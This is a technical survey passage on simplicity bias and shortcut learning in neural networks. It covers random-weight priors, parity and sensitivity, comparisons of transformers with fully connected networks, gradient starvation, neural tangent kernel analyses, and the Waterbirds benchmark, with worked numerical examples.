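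Mingard and colleagues could test this because their units used the activation function tanh, which converts a unit's total input into an output between −1 and 1. When the random weights of such a network are large, small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer, and similar inputs get unrelated outputs. The researchers could therefore weaken the simplicity bias by increasing the spread of the weights, σ_w, without changing the architecture.

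With σ_w = 1, every level of complexity was nearly equally likely, as in the last row of the table. With σ_w = 8, nearly all the draws gave complex functions, even though the researchers estimated that the simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function. The average probability is only 3 × 10⁻³⁹, so each of the simplest functions would turn up only about three times in 10¹⁴ draws.

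### Training on half of the inputs

For the main test, the researchers chose a target function, trained networks on its values for 64 of the 128 inputs, and tested them on the other 64. Any such training set fits 2⁶⁴ functions, or about 2 × 10¹⁹. An unbiased learner, which picks one of these at random, did no better than chance on the test inputs.

The researchers trained the networks with a variant of **stochastic gradient descent**. This procedure takes a small random batch of examples, calculates how a slight change in each weight would affect the error on that batch, and adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce that error. They trained from 1,000 random starting points, stopping each run when the network made no errors on the training inputs.

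Networks with σ_w = 1 did much better than networks with σ_w = 8 on simple targets, but both did badly on very complex ones. The function that the σ_w = 1 networks returned most often was usually simpler than the target, while the σ_w = 8 networks usually returned functions more complex than the target. A strong simplicity bias is therefore useful only if the target is simple, as we would expect from the no-free-lunch theorems.

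In another test, with 100 training inputs, the researchers discarded every learned function above a chosen limit of complexity. All the learners did best when the limit equalled the complexity of the target. As the limit rose, the unbiased learner's error grew steadily, but the error of the σ_w = 1 networks hardly changed because they rarely returned complex functions. Their preference for simple functions had the same effect as a strict limit, but they could still learn complex ones.

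This setting also has an exact counterpart of grue, a function that agrees with the target on the 64 training inputs and gives the opposite answer on the other 64. If the experimenter chose the training inputs at random, describing this function requires specifying which inputs were chosen, which takes about 124 bits, compared with about 20 for grue's date. If the training set had instead consisted of all the inputs that begin with 0, the counterpart of grue would be "follow the target, but reverse the answer if the first bit is 1", which takes only a few extra bits to describe. A simplicity bias therefore protects strongly against gerrymandering when the training cases are a random sample, and much less when they differ from the new cases in some easily described way.

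### Predicting what training will find

The prior describes networks before training, and training could give them quite different preferences. Mingard and colleagues used Bayes's rule to check whether it does. In that calculation, as with green and grue, the examples eliminate some rules and leave the relative odds of the rest unchanged.

If a function gives the wrong answer on a share ε of all inputs, its chance of surviving m random training examples is about (1 − ε)^m. The chance that a trained network ends up with function f should then be roughly proportional to

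P(f) × (1 − ε)^m.

A function that is wrong on 10% of inputs has about a one in eight chance (0.9²⁰) of fitting all of 20 examples. With a prior proportional to 2^(−K), where K is a function's complexity in bits, a network would be as likely to learn this function as the target if this function were three bits simpler. With 40 examples, it would have to be about six bits simpler.

Calculations of this kind, which use only the prior and the data and group functions by complexity, matched the main trends in what the trained networks learned across several targets, several training set sizes and both weight scales. This match is the strongest evidence in the study. Large starting weights also change how gradient descent proceeds, so the training process could have caused the poor results with σ_w = 8, but the match makes that less likely.

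Similar effects appeared in fully connected networks trained on 1,000 pictures of handwritten digits or 5,000 CIFAR-10 photographs. Larger starting weights and additional layers both made generalisation worse. For the digits, random networks with larger weights were also much more likely to compute complex functions. The researchers could not calculate the full prediction for pictures, so this evidence rests only on an analogy with the small logic functions.

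The prior depends on both the architecture and how engineers draw the starting weights. ReLU, another common activation function, passes on positive inputs and replaces negative ones with zero. In networks that use it, the prior barely changes with the scale of the weights, so the architecture accounts for more of the preference. No result of this kind shows that simple rules are more likely to be true. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) stress in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* that no theorem connects the simplicity of an individual rule with good generalisation.

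### Whether gradient descent adds a preference

Gradient descent can favour some solutions over others that fit the training data equally well. For example, a rule might multiply two inputs by weights w₁ and w₂, add the results, and be trained on one example whose inputs are both 1 and whose correct answer is 2. Every pair of weights that adds up to 2 fits this example. If both weights start at zero, gradient descent changes them equally and stops at w₁ = w₂ = 1, which has the smallest sum of squares of all the pairs that fit. But if the weights start at 2 and 0, they already fit, and training leaves them there. Zhang and colleagues point out that for linear rules like this one, gradient descent leads to solutions with small weights even when the training objective doesn't reward them.

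The randomness of the batches can also affect how well a network generalises. Pesme, Pillaud-Vivien and Flammarion (2021), in *Implicit Bias of SGD for Diagonal Linear Networks*, analysed a simplified network that computes a linear rule whose coefficients are products of trained weights. They proved that an idealised form of stochastic gradient descent always reaches a solution that generalises better than the one it would reach without the randomness. The benefit was larger when the training error fell more slowly.

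Researchers disagree about how much this matters in ordinary networks. According to the volume hypothesis, proposed in 2023, rules that generalise well occupy a much larger share of the space of possible weights than rules that don't, so almost any method of finding a fit would tend to return a good one. To test this by "guess and check", its proponents drew random weights repeatedly and kept only the networks that fit all the training examples. These networks generalised in much the same way as trained ones. They concluded that the architecture is the main source of the preference and gradient descent a secondary one.

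*Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (2024) examines the same comparison in more detail and reports a clear bias from gradient descent. Trained networks had larger margins, meaning their outputs were further from the point where the answer would change, and they generalised significantly better than random networks that fit the same data. But extra layers harmed random and trained networks in similar ways, which suggests that this harm comes from the architecture.

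Guess and check is practical only with very small training sets. For an unbiased learner, each additional yes/no example halves the chance that a random guess fits them all, and even a helpful prior only slows the decline. The method therefore gives good evidence about small problems but little about large networks. Mingard and colleagues think the prior largely explains why large networks generalise at all, but that gradient descent may help explain why some generalise better than others. They also suspect that much of the recent progress in large language models comes from preferences that training adds. Their view seems the most reasonable reading of the evidence, because measuring a prior with random weights can't show which features a network will construct during training.

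### A short rule that is hard to find

Parity is a good test of what "simple" means for a network. The parity of a set of bits is 1 if an odd number of them are 1, and 0 otherwise. Researchers usually give networks a version in which only some of the input bits count, and the network has to learn which. If the first, third and fourth bits count, the input 10110 has three ones in those positions, so the answer is 1.

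This rule can be stated briefly by listing the positions that count and adding the word "odd". But changing any one of those bits always changes the answer, so someone who knows all but one of them can't predict the answer better than chance, because the missing bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1.

Majority, which returns whichever value is more common among the relevant bits, is very different. The table shows how often the best possible guess is right when five bits are relevant and the guesser knows only some of them.

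| Relevant bits known | Majority of five bits | Parity of five bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 69% | 50% |
| 2 | 69% | 50% |
| 3 | 81% | 50% |
| 4 | 81% | 50% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% |

Gradient descent works by small improvements. For majority, a network that begins to use one relevant bit immediately makes fewer errors, and it can add the others later. For parity, using one bit, or even four of the five, brings no improvement, so the training examples give very little indication of which way to adjust the weights. *Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) reviews earlier theory showing that, in the worst case, any method that learns only from averages over the data needs a number of queries that grows exponentially with the size of the problem. Experiments with standard networks have also found long periods without visible progress, followed by a sudden jump in accuracy.

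The examples contain enough information to identify the rule, so the difficulty comes from the method of search. When eight of 16 bits count, there are only 12,870 possible parity rules, and each random example eliminates about half of the remaining wrong ones. A program limited to these rules could check them all and would usually need only about 20 examples to find the right one, compared with the 8,000 that Paren gave networks.

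Whether parity counts as simple therefore depends on the measure. Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Trapped by simplicity*, use **sensitivity**, which they define by changing each bit in turn, finding the probability that the answer changes, and adding up these probabilities:

I[f] = Σᵢ Pr( f(x) ≠ f(x with bit i changed) ).

A constant function has sensitivity 0, the majority of five bits has sensitivity 1.875, and the parity of five bits has sensitivity 5, the highest possible for five bits. Parity is therefore among the most complex functions by sensitivity, even though it is among the simplest by description length. The claim that networks prefer simple rules is ambiguous without a stated measure of simplicity. Sensitivity seems to be the better guide for gradient training.

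### Transformers and fully connected networks

Paren compared two architectures on parity. One was a small **transformer**, the design behind current language models, in which each position in a sequence can draw on information from other positions. The other was a fully connected network, the simpler type that Mingard and colleagues studied. In each task, about half of the input bits counted towards the parity, and the rule was harder to find when there were more bits.

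With 8,000 training examples, both networks reliably learned parity on 16-bit inputs. There are 65,536 such inputs, so they also got right the seven-eighths they hadn't seen, even though memorising the examples and guessing elsewhere would have fitted the training data perfectly too. With ten times as many examples and the same number of updates, the fully connected network could learn parity on 22 bits, but the transformer did worse than it had with the smaller training set.

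The next table gives the transformer's average accuracy on 18-bit parity, first on the training examples and then on test examples.

| Training examples | 10,000 updates | Updates in proportion to the data |
|---|---|---|
| 2,400 | 99.3% / 53.7% | 81.7% / 49.4% |
| 8,000 | 88.9% / 75.7% | 86.7% / 70.5% |
| 24,000 | 59.4% / 54.9% | 79.2% / 61.0% |
| 80,000 | 50.6% / 50.1% | 100% / 100% |

With 2,400 examples, the transformer memorised almost all of them but didn't generalise to new inputs. With 80,000 examples and 10,000 updates, it couldn't fit the training data. With ten times as many updates, it solved the problem completely. (The two settings are identical at 8,000 examples, so the gap there roughly shows how much the averages vary between sets of runs.) The rule a network learns can therefore depend on how long training lasts and how often it repeats each example, even with the same architecture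 and target.

Paren also gave a fixed share of the training examples the wrong label. The fully connected network often memorised the errors, while the transformer was more likely to learn the underlying parity rule. Overall, transformers were harmed less by noise than fully connected networks were, but more by long parity rules. He attributes both results to transformers' stronger simplicity bias.

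In another experiment, the data contained one parity feature that was always right and five short ones that were each right only 60% of the time. The short features were more available, meaning the networks could extract and use them more easily. With 8,000 examples, both networks reached about 99.9% accuracy on the training data, but they struggled to learn the perfect feature once it was ten bits long. When the weak features had only two bits each, the networks didn't fail until the perfect feature reached 14 bits. A steady supply of fresh examples helped the fully connected network but often made the transformer worse.

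These comparisons don't isolate the effect of architecture. The transformer had about 35 times as many weights as the fully connected network at the same width setting. Paren also trained it with a different learning rate and with weight decay, which he did not use for the fully connected network. He says the results reflect the type of network together with these choices. All the networks were small, and he trained them only on artificial data.

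### When noise makes the wrong rule simpler

Peters and colleagues randomly flipped each input bit with some probability during training, instead of changing the labels, and tested on clean inputs. They compared transformers with LSTMs, an older type of network that reads a sequence one item at a time.

Transformers did well when the target was parity or the majority of an odd number of bits. On one set of majority tasks, with 2,000 training examples and modest noise, the median transformer beat the best of 300 LSTMs. Transformers also learned the parity of four bits out of 20 more often than LSTMs did.

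Unlike most functions, though, these targets are also the best rules for predicting the label from noisy inputs. Suppose the true answer is 1 only if four particular bits are all 1, and noise reverses each bit 30% of the time. When all four appear to be 1, the chance that they really are is 0.7⁴, or about 24%. The best prediction is therefore 0 even then, so always predicting 0 beats applying the true rule to noisy data. For random functions of many bits, Peters and colleagues proved that the best rule for noisy inputs has lower sensitivity on average than the target. In 3,200 experiments with random functions of five to eight bits, transformers came close to the best possible accuracy on noisy data but usually failed to learn the target.

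That failure isn't necessarily due to inductive bias, since any learner that minimises errors on noisy data would tend towards the same wrong rule. The researchers therefore constructed a target that was almost as accurate on noisy data as the best rule, but much more sensitive. Transformers moved towards the less sensitive rule. LSTMs also failed, but because they memorised the training data. When the researchers added a term to the training objective that rewarded high sensitivity, some transformers learned the target. The term worked only within a narrow range of strengths, but this is still good evidence that a preference for low sensitivity had caused the failure. The simplicity bias that helps a network ignore noise can therefore also prevent it from learning the correct rule.

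### Changing the architecture

If a network's simplicity bias comes from its architecture, a different architecture should be able to remove it. The effect of weight scale in tanh networks already suggests this. Paren summarises two further studies by Teney and colleagues. In 2024, they proposed that the bias depends on particular components, including the activation function, connections that skip layers, and steps that rescale the signals between layers. In 2025, they designed networks with special activation functions that favoured complex functions instead. Neural networks therefore don't have to prefer simple rules. The preference comes partly from components that engineers chose, often because they made training work well.

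A more theoretical result connects simplicity with the size of the weights. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, considers looped transformers, which apply the same layers repeatedly and can in this way run any computer program. Each weight must be a multiple of a fixed step δ. Let N(f) be the smallest possible sum of the absolute values of the weights, measured in steps of δ, in a looped transformer that computes the function f. Musat proves that

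N(f) ≈ K(f) / log₂ K(f),

where K(f) is now true Kolmogorov complexity, and the ratio of the two sides approaches 1 as K(f) grows. The same holds for sums of squares and other powers.

One direction of the proof shows that a network with few non-zero weights has a short description, because the description can list the position and value of each and omit the zeros. The other direction shows that a program can be stored in the pattern of zero and non-zero weights. Choosing one position among a million takes about 20 bits, so each non-zero weight can carry far more information through its position than through its value, which is why the formula contains a logarithm.

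Weight decay pushes networks towards small weights, so at a suitable strength it favours short programs. But the theorem describes only the best possible solution, not the one that training finds. It also concerns very complex functions, for which a difference of 20 bits, such as the one between green and grue, is negligible in the ratio.

Musat also asked whether random weights in looped networks would favour short programs, as they seem to do in Mingard and colleagues' networks. His partial answer is no, because if the weights are drawn independently, then as the networks become ever larger, either small total weights almost never occur or almost all the networks produce no output. A preference for small weights during training is therefore different from a preference in the prior, even if both favour simple functions. Neither guarantees that training will find a simple function. Parity,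 for example, has a short program, so a looped transformer with small weights can compute it, but gradient descent may not find those weights in the time available.

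## Images with two sufficient cues, and why networks use the easier one

If a network is slow to find a hard rule such as parity, and the training data also contain an easy feature that gives the right answer, the network can fit every example with the easy feature and never learn the hard rule.

### Digits joined to vehicles

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, built images to test this. Half of each image was a handwritten digit, and the other half was a photograph of a vehicle. One class paired a 0 with a car, and the other paired a 1 with a truck. The digit is enough to identify the class, and the photograph is almost enough. A network called GoogLeNet reached 95.4% accuracy when trained only on the photographs.

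The researchers trained four standard image classifiers on 50,000 of the joined images, and all four reached 100% accuracy. To find out which half the networks were using, they scrambled one half at a time. For example, they replaced the digit in each test image with one from another image chosen at random, and left the photograph unchanged. A network that classifies by the photograph would still do well, while one that classifies by the digit would do no better than chance.

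The table gives the AUC, which measures how well a network's outputs separate the two classes. Perfect separation scores 1.00 and chance scores 0.50.

| Network | Intact images | Photograph scrambled | Digit scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| GoogLeNet | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.52 |
| ResNet50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| DenseNet121 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.53 |

None of the four networks used the photograph. Scrambling it didn't even lower their confidence, although a 0 paired with a truck should lower the confidence of a network that uses both halves. The result was the same with other digits, and with airplanes and ships instead of cars and trucks. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) reports that a network trained on ten digits and ten kinds of photograph also relied mainly on the digits, even after longer training.

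To define "easier" exactly, Shah and colleagues also made artificial data in which each feature is a position along a line. For the simplest feature, a single cut separates the two classes. For a harder feature, the classes alternate in five or seven bands, so separating them takes four or six cuts. Networks trained on data with one single-cut feature and 249 banded features used only the single-cut one, even though each feature alone was enough to classify every example correctly.

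In the next experiment, the easy single-cut feature gave the right answer only 95% of the time, while 49 seven-band features were always right. The same networks reached about 100% accuracy on test data when trained without the easy feature, but only about 95% when trained with it, and scrambling it then reduced their accuracy to chance. This result is stronger than the one for digits and vehicles because the preference for the easy feature caused errors even on held-out data from the same distribution as the training data.

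### Remedies that failed

Shah and colleagues found that many standard changes to training made no difference on the artificial data. They tried three optimisers (methods for turning gradients into weight updates), four activation functions, weight decay, and dropout, which switches off random units during training. When the easy feature was 95% reliable, they searched 180 combinations of settings for each network, and the networks with the best settings still relied on it.

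Combining the predictions of several networks also failed. When the easy feature was right 75% of the time, groups of three, five and ten networks all stayed at 75% accuracy, because every network used that feature and made the same mistakes. Adversarial training, which trains a network on inputs altered to mislead it, led networks to combine several simple features but not to use any complex ones.

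Networks can still learn from the photograph. Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, got a small four-layer network to do so by changing the training procedure. He first trained the network normally, then split each layer's weights into components, ranked by how strongly the layer responds to them, and recorded the three strongest input patterns. Next he restarted from new random weights and removed those patterns from the weights and from every update. After each further round of training, he added the new network's three strongest patterns to the list of patterns to remove.

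His test was harsher than scrambling because he replaced either the digit or the vehicle in every image with one from the opposite class. In the early rounds, swapping the digits caused errors on nearly 100% of images, while swapping the vehicles had almost no effect. In later rounds, swapping the vehicles caused errors on more than 70% of images, and the error rate from swapping the digits fell below 50%.

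The architecture and the examples were therefore sufficient for learning about vehicles, but ordinary training didn't lead the network to do so. The method is more like gradually erasing the digit than teaching a network to weigh both halves. As the rounds went on, the network used finer and finer strokes of the digits, until the restrictions had destroyed most of the digit signal and it turned to the photograph. Its accuracy on normal held-out images also fell. The method does have the advantage that nobody has to say in advance where the digit is. However, it didn't carry over to larger image networks. Groups of networks trained this way scored 30.4% on a new classification task, against 29.8% for groups that differed only in their random starting weights.

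### Predictivity and availability

Accuracy on the training data can't explain a preference for a feature that is right less often. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) therefore distinguishes a feature's **predictivity**, which is how often it gives the right answer on the training data, from its **availability**, which is how easily a given learner can extract and use it. Unlike predictivity, availability depends on the learner as well as the data.

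Their experiments varied the two independently. Each example had two hidden numbers, one for each feature, and the sign of each number predicted the class with a chosen reliability. The researchers then multiplied each number by a chosen strength and spread it over 100 inputs. Multiplying a feature by a larger strength makes it more available without making it any more accurate. (They also varied availability by passing a feature through layers of random units, which a network has to undo to recover it.)

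A good classifier should use both features to some extent, so the researchers compared each network with the best possible classifier for the same data. They defined shortcut bias as the network's reliance on the more available feature minus the best classifier's reliance on it, on a scale from −1 to +1. A value of zero means the network uses the feature exactly as much as its predictivity justifies.

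When both features were right 90% of the time, networks preferred the more available one. With a large enough difference in strength, they also preferred a feature that was right less often. For example, they could prefer a feature that was right 85% of the time to one that was right 90% of the time if the first was 64 times as strong. Deeper networks had a larger bias towards the more available feature.

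Linear models, whose output is a weighted sum of the inputs, were relatively unbiased. Adding a single hidden layer of ReLU or tanh units created a clear bias. This suggests that the architecture is one cause, since the data and the starting weights were the same.

The effect also appeared when researchers drew a circle and a square on each picture and used the colour of each shape as a feature. ResNet-18, a smaller version of ResNet-50, relied too much on the larger shape, even when its colour was less predictive. Area may help explain why networks classify photographs by their backgrounds. It can't explain the result with digits and vehicles, because the two halves of each image were the same size. The digit was more available because each 0 or 1 looks much like the others, while cars and trucks vary in colour, angle and surroundings.

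### How confidence removes the pressure to learn

Availability explains why a network learns one feature first, but not why it stops there. The explanation lies partly in **cross-entropy**, the usual measure of error for classifiers. If a network gives the correct answer a probability p, its cross-entropy loss on that example is −ln p. The network calculates p from a score s, where p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), and the gradient of the loss with respect to that score has size

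1 − p.

The gradient approaches its maximum of 1 when the network is confidently wrong. It is 0.5 when the network is undecided, 0.1 when it is 90% confident in the right answer, and 0.01 at 99%. This gradient multiplies the update to every weight, including the weights that could detect trucks. Once the digit has made the network 99% confident, the example's updates towards learning any other feature are therefore scaled to only about 1% of their maximum.

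A toy version of the experiment shows how much this matters. Suppose that a rule has one weight for the digit, a, and one for the photograph, b, that both cues are always right, and that the digit's signal is five times as strong. The score for the correct answer is then s = 5a + b. Both weights start at zero, and training changes them like this:

1. Each update raises a in proportion to 5(1 − p) and b in proportion to 1 − p, so a is always five times b.
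2. The digit therefore contributes 5a = 25b to the score, and the photograph contributes b.
3. At 99% confidence the score is about 4.6, of which the digit supplies 4.42 and the photograph 0.18.
4. Both updates have now shrunk to a fiftieth of their starting size.

If we cover the digit at this point, the photograph alone gives the right answer a probability of only 54%. Trained on photographs alone, the same rule would reach 99%, but it would need 26 times as many updates. If we continue training on both cues for that long, the photograph's contribution rises only to 0.30, which corresponds to a probability of 58%.

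This toy rule is linear, yet it relies heavily on the stronger cue, while the linear models of Hermann and colleagues had little bias. The results differ because their features were sometimes wrong, which left a single best linear rule for a model to converge on. Strengthening a feature doesn't change that rule's predictions, because the feature's weight can shrink to compensate. When both cues are always right, infinitely many combinations of a and b fit the examples, and the updates determine which one the model learns.

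*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect **gradient starvation**, in a case where frequent features slowed the learning of rare ones. In *Gradient Starvation*, Pezeshki and colleagues (2020) formally defined one feature as starving another if strengthening the first reduces the trained network's response to the second. They proved that this happens under three simplifying assumptions: the network is very wide, there are two classes, and there are two features of unequal strength that overlap slightly in the examples they affect.

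They also trained networks to separate two interlocking crescents of points on a plane. When no straight line could separate the crescents, the network used both the horizontal and the vertical position and learned a curved boundary. When they moved the crescents slightly apart, so that a straight line could just separate them, the network used only the horizontal position, and its boundary passed very close to some of the points. Longer training, weight decay, dropout and a different architecture did not restore the curved boundary.

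A penalty on large scores, which Pezeshki and colleagues call spectral decoupling, did bring it back. It discourages a network from becoming extremely confident because of one feature. The penalty helps if some examples have a weak version of the easy feature, since the network then needs another feature to give them similar scores. It would not help with the toy rule above, where changing the pressure on the score affects both weights in the same proportion.

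### When the easy feature is sometimes wrong

When a shortcut has exceptions, training continues to push the network to learn other features. Suppose a network uses only a shortcut that is wrong on a share λ of the examples. Its loss is lowest when it gives the shortcut's answer a probability of 1 − λ. The gradient then has size λ on each example where the shortcut is right and 1 − λ on each exception, so its average size is 2λ(1 − λ).

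| How often the shortcut is right | Average gradient left for a feature that is always right |
|---|---|
| (before training) | 0.5 |
| 90% | 0.18 |
| 95% | 0.095 |
| 99% | 0.020 |
| 99.9% | 0.002 |

With a shortcut that is right 90% of the time, more than a third of the original pressure remains. This fits an experiment by Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, in which networks classified coloured digits. They learned the colour quickly, but the shape of the digit became dominant later. Training with smaller batches reduced the reliance on colour, while adding random noise to the images increased it. (The theory that Li and colleagues offer for this assumes that the network already contains separate parts for colour and shape, which is a large part of what needs explaining.)

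But a network can also respond to the remaining pressure by memorising the exceptions. In the experiment with a 95% reliable single-cut feature, Shah and colleagues' networks reached between 98% and 99.9% accuracy on the training data but only about 95% on new data. They had memorised most of the exceptions without learning the banded features that would have explained them. Exceptions therefore push a network to learn the core feature only if memorising them is harder than learning that feature.

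### The neural tangent kernel

The toy rule had two weights, and real networks have millions. To extend the analysis, researchers use the **neural tangent kernel**, a number for each pair of inputs that says how much an update made for one input changes the network's output on the other. If f(x) is the output for input x, the kernel is

k(x, x′) = the sum over all weights w of (∂f(x)/∂w) × (∂f(x′)/∂w).

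For two images of the same class in the toy example, k = 5 × 5 + 1 × 1 = 26. The digits account for 25 of this and the photographs for 1, the same ratio as their contributions to the score.

The kernel normally changes as the weights change. In an extremely wide network, however, each weight moves so little that the kernel stays almost constant, and the course of training becomes fairly easy to calculate. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, explain the main result. The network's errors across the training examples can be divided into independent patterns, each with a number called its eigenvalue, λᵢ. (This λ is unrelated to the share of exceptions.) If training minimises squared error, then after time t the share of pattern i that remains is

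e^(−ηλᵢt),

where η sets the size of the updates. If one pattern has an eigenvalue of 10 and another has an eigenvalue of 1, then when 99% of the first error has gone, 63% of the second is still there. In this theory, an available feature is one that lines up with patterns of large eigenvalue. When Lim and colleagues trained networks on digits with a small patch in the corner as a shortcut, the parts of the output with the largest eigenvalues depended on the patch.

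Hermann and colleagues used the kernel to prove that ReLU networks are biased towards available features and linear networks are not, which matches their experiments. The proof covers very wide two-layer networks, assumes that examples of the same class are tightly clustered, and uses an approximation of the ReLU kernel.

Lim and colleagues call the assumption of tight clusters risky because real examples are scattered. They find that even a linear network is biased towards a shortcut if most examples share it. Their formula for the best linear rule can illustrate this. Consider four groups of examples whose centres are at distance 1 from the origin, in directions at right angles to one another. Two large groups each contain 45% of the examples, and two small groups each contain 5%. If the examples are widely scattered, with variance 1 in every direction, the rule gives the direction of a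 large group 6.5 times as much weight as that of a small one. If the variance is 0.01, the ratio is only 1.2.

The two papers can both be right, despite appearing to contradict each other, because they measure different things. Lim and colleagues describe how much the best linear rule relies on the shortcut, and Hermann and colleagues subtract that amount before they speak of bias. Lim and colleagues' results imply that, in practice, removing the learner's own preference may still leave considerable reliance on the shortcut because of the proportions of the data. They also show that this reliance can persist under a penalty on large scores.

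A more serious weakness of the kernel account is that it keeps the network's features fixed. Ordinary networks change their features a lot during training, which is much of why they work well.

### A proof for the XOR model

*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) avoids that restriction. It analyses a two-layer ReLU network in which all the weights can change freely during ordinary stochastic gradient descent on cross-entropy. It uses a very simple problem to make the proof possible.

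Each input is a row of d values, each +1 or −1. The label is +1 if the first two values differ and −1 if they are the same. This rule, called **exclusive or** (XOR), is the parity of two bits, so neither value predicts the label on its own. The third value is the shortcut, which equals the label except on a share λ of the examples. The other values are random.

The proof follows the weights of each hidden unit through three stages.

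1. Very early in training, the unit's weight on the shortcut takes the same sign as the unit's outgoing weight, which carries its signal to the network's output.
2. These two weights then reinforce each other, because the update to each is proportional to the other. The response to the shortcut grows exponentially and soon exceeds the response to everything else.
3. The network becomes confident on most examples, and the updates shrink. The response to the shortcut still grows, but slowly, and the response to XOR stays very small.

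As d grows, the network's accuracy at the end of training approaches 100% on examples where the shortcut is right and 0% on those where it is wrong. By then the network has trained on about as many examples as it would need to learn XOR without the shortcut, so the shortcut's presence prevented it from learning XOR in that time.

The theorem requires λ to shrink towards zero as d grows, so that exceptions almost disappear. It covers training only up to a certain point and assumes every batch consists of new examples, so the network can't memorise them. Preliminary simulations by LaBonte and Muthukumar suggest that, with a fixed share of exceptions, the network eventually learns XOR too and keeps the shortcut, with different hidden units handling the two rules. This agrees with the table above, where the pressure to learn a second feature vanishes only when the shortcut is almost never wrong.

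### Networks that have already learned features

Nearly all of these results concern networks that start from random weights, whose prior preference for simple functions would also favour the digit. A large pretrained model, however, may already detect a truck as easily as a 1 when fine-tuning starts. A feature's availability depends on the learner, so an ordering measured in untrained networks needn't hold for a pretrained one.

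Shah and colleagues trained a small network on seven-band features until it was always right, then added an easier single-cut feature and trained it further. The network kept using the banded features but began to use the easy one as well. When they mixed its weights half and half with random ones before the further training, it ended up relying on the easy feature alone. Earlier learning can therefore weaken the preference for easy features, at least when it supplied exactly the features the new task needs. Pretraining on a broad dataset may or may not supply them.

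The proofs are difficult to extend to such models. A pretrained network's kernel differs from a random network's, the XOR analysis starts from small random weights, and neither proof covers transformers.

Language models also can't become as confident as image networks, because text usually allows several next words. Yunis points out that a language model therefore cannot bring its training error to zero, so some pressure to find more features always remains. This may be why methods that work for images don't transfer easily to text. When Yunis rewarded image networks for representing examples differently from earlier networks, accuracy on a new task rose from 29.8% to 35.7%. The same reward did not help small language models on unfamiliar text.

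Fine-tuning a language model to classify text is closer to the experiments with digits and vehicles. There are few labels and the model can quickly become 99% confident, so starvation could occur as it does in smaller networks. Which feature the model would use depends on what pretraining has made available, and experiments that start from random weights can't measure that.

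## Birds and backgrounds, and how the amount of data changes the choice

In the images that joined digits to vehicles, the two cues always agreed, so no training example counted against either. Shortcuts in real datasets usually have exceptions, such as the occasional photograph of a cow on a beach, and larger datasets contain more of them. The feature a network uses may therefore depend on how much data it has.

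### Waterbirds

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built a dataset with a fixed share of exceptions. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto pictures of water (an ocean or a lake) or land (a bamboo or broadleaf forest). A network has to classify each bird as a waterbird, such as a gull, pelican or mallard, or as a landbird. The bird is the core feature and the background is the spurious one.

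In the training images, 95% of the waterbirds appear on water and 95% of the landbirds appear on land. The dataset, called Waterbirds, has 4,795 training images. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, give the four group sizes:

| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

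A rule that used only the background would be right on 95% of new images with the same mix of birds and backgrounds, but wrong on every landbird on water and every waterbird on land. Because average accuracy doesn't reveal this failure, researchers calculate the accuracy for each of the four groups and report the lowest. This is the **worst-group accuracy**, and it is 0% for the background rule. In the test set, Sagawa and colleagues placed each kind of bird equally often on land and on water to get enough examples of the rare combinations.

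They fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50 until it classified every training image correctly. On new images, its average accuracy was 97.3%, with each group weighted by its share of the training data, but its worst-group accuracy was only 60.0%. The network had clearly learned something about birds, since using only the background would give 0% accuracy in the worst group.

### What a rule costs in bits

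Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, use description length to explain how the amount of data affects which features a learner chooses. Suppose a friend already has the images, and we want to send the labels in as few bits as possible. We can send a rule for predicting the labels, then the extra information our friend needs to correct its predictions. Stating the rule p takes L(p) bits. If the rule gives the correct label a probability of q, sending that label takes another −log₂ q bits.

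Even the best possible rule may leave some uncertainty about the labels. Let H be the average number of bits per label that the best rule needs, and let D(p) be the excess that rule p needs on top of that. The expected total for N examples is

L(p) + N × (H + D(p)).

The term N × H is the same for every rule, so the cheapest rule is the one with the smallest value of

L(p) + N × D(p).

We count the first term once and the second for every example. The total is therefore smallest for a short, inaccurate rule when there is little data, and may become smallest for a longer, more accurate one as N grows. Marty and colleagues hypothesise that trained networks choose features approximately as this formula predicts.

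The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a network could classify pictures of digits by their colour, by their shape, or by memorising small watermarks in the pictures, and that only the shape rule works in new conditions. The last three columns give the total number of bits each rule requires.

| Rule | Bits to state it | Excess bits per image | 1,000 images | 20,000 images | 200,000 images |
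|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 100 | 0.3 | 400 | 6,100 | 60,100 |
| Shape | 1,000 | 0.1 | 1,100 | 3,000 | 21,000 |
| Watermarks | 10,000 | 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

To find where two rules cost the same, we divide the difference in their fixed costs by the difference in their costs per image:

- Colour and shape: (1,000 − 100) / (0.3 − 0.1) = 4,500 images.
- Shape and watermarks: (10,000 − 1,000) / (0.1 − 0) = 90,000 images.

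Shape offers the best balance of simplicity and accuracy between these two dataset sizes, a range that Marty and colleagues call the robustness window. More data helps at first, because colour's errors come to outweigh its simplicity. Beyond 90,000 images, more data does harm, because the accuracy gained by memorising the watermarks outweighs the added complexity. An engineer who tested only on held-out pictures from the same source would not notice the harm, since accuracy on those pictures would improve.

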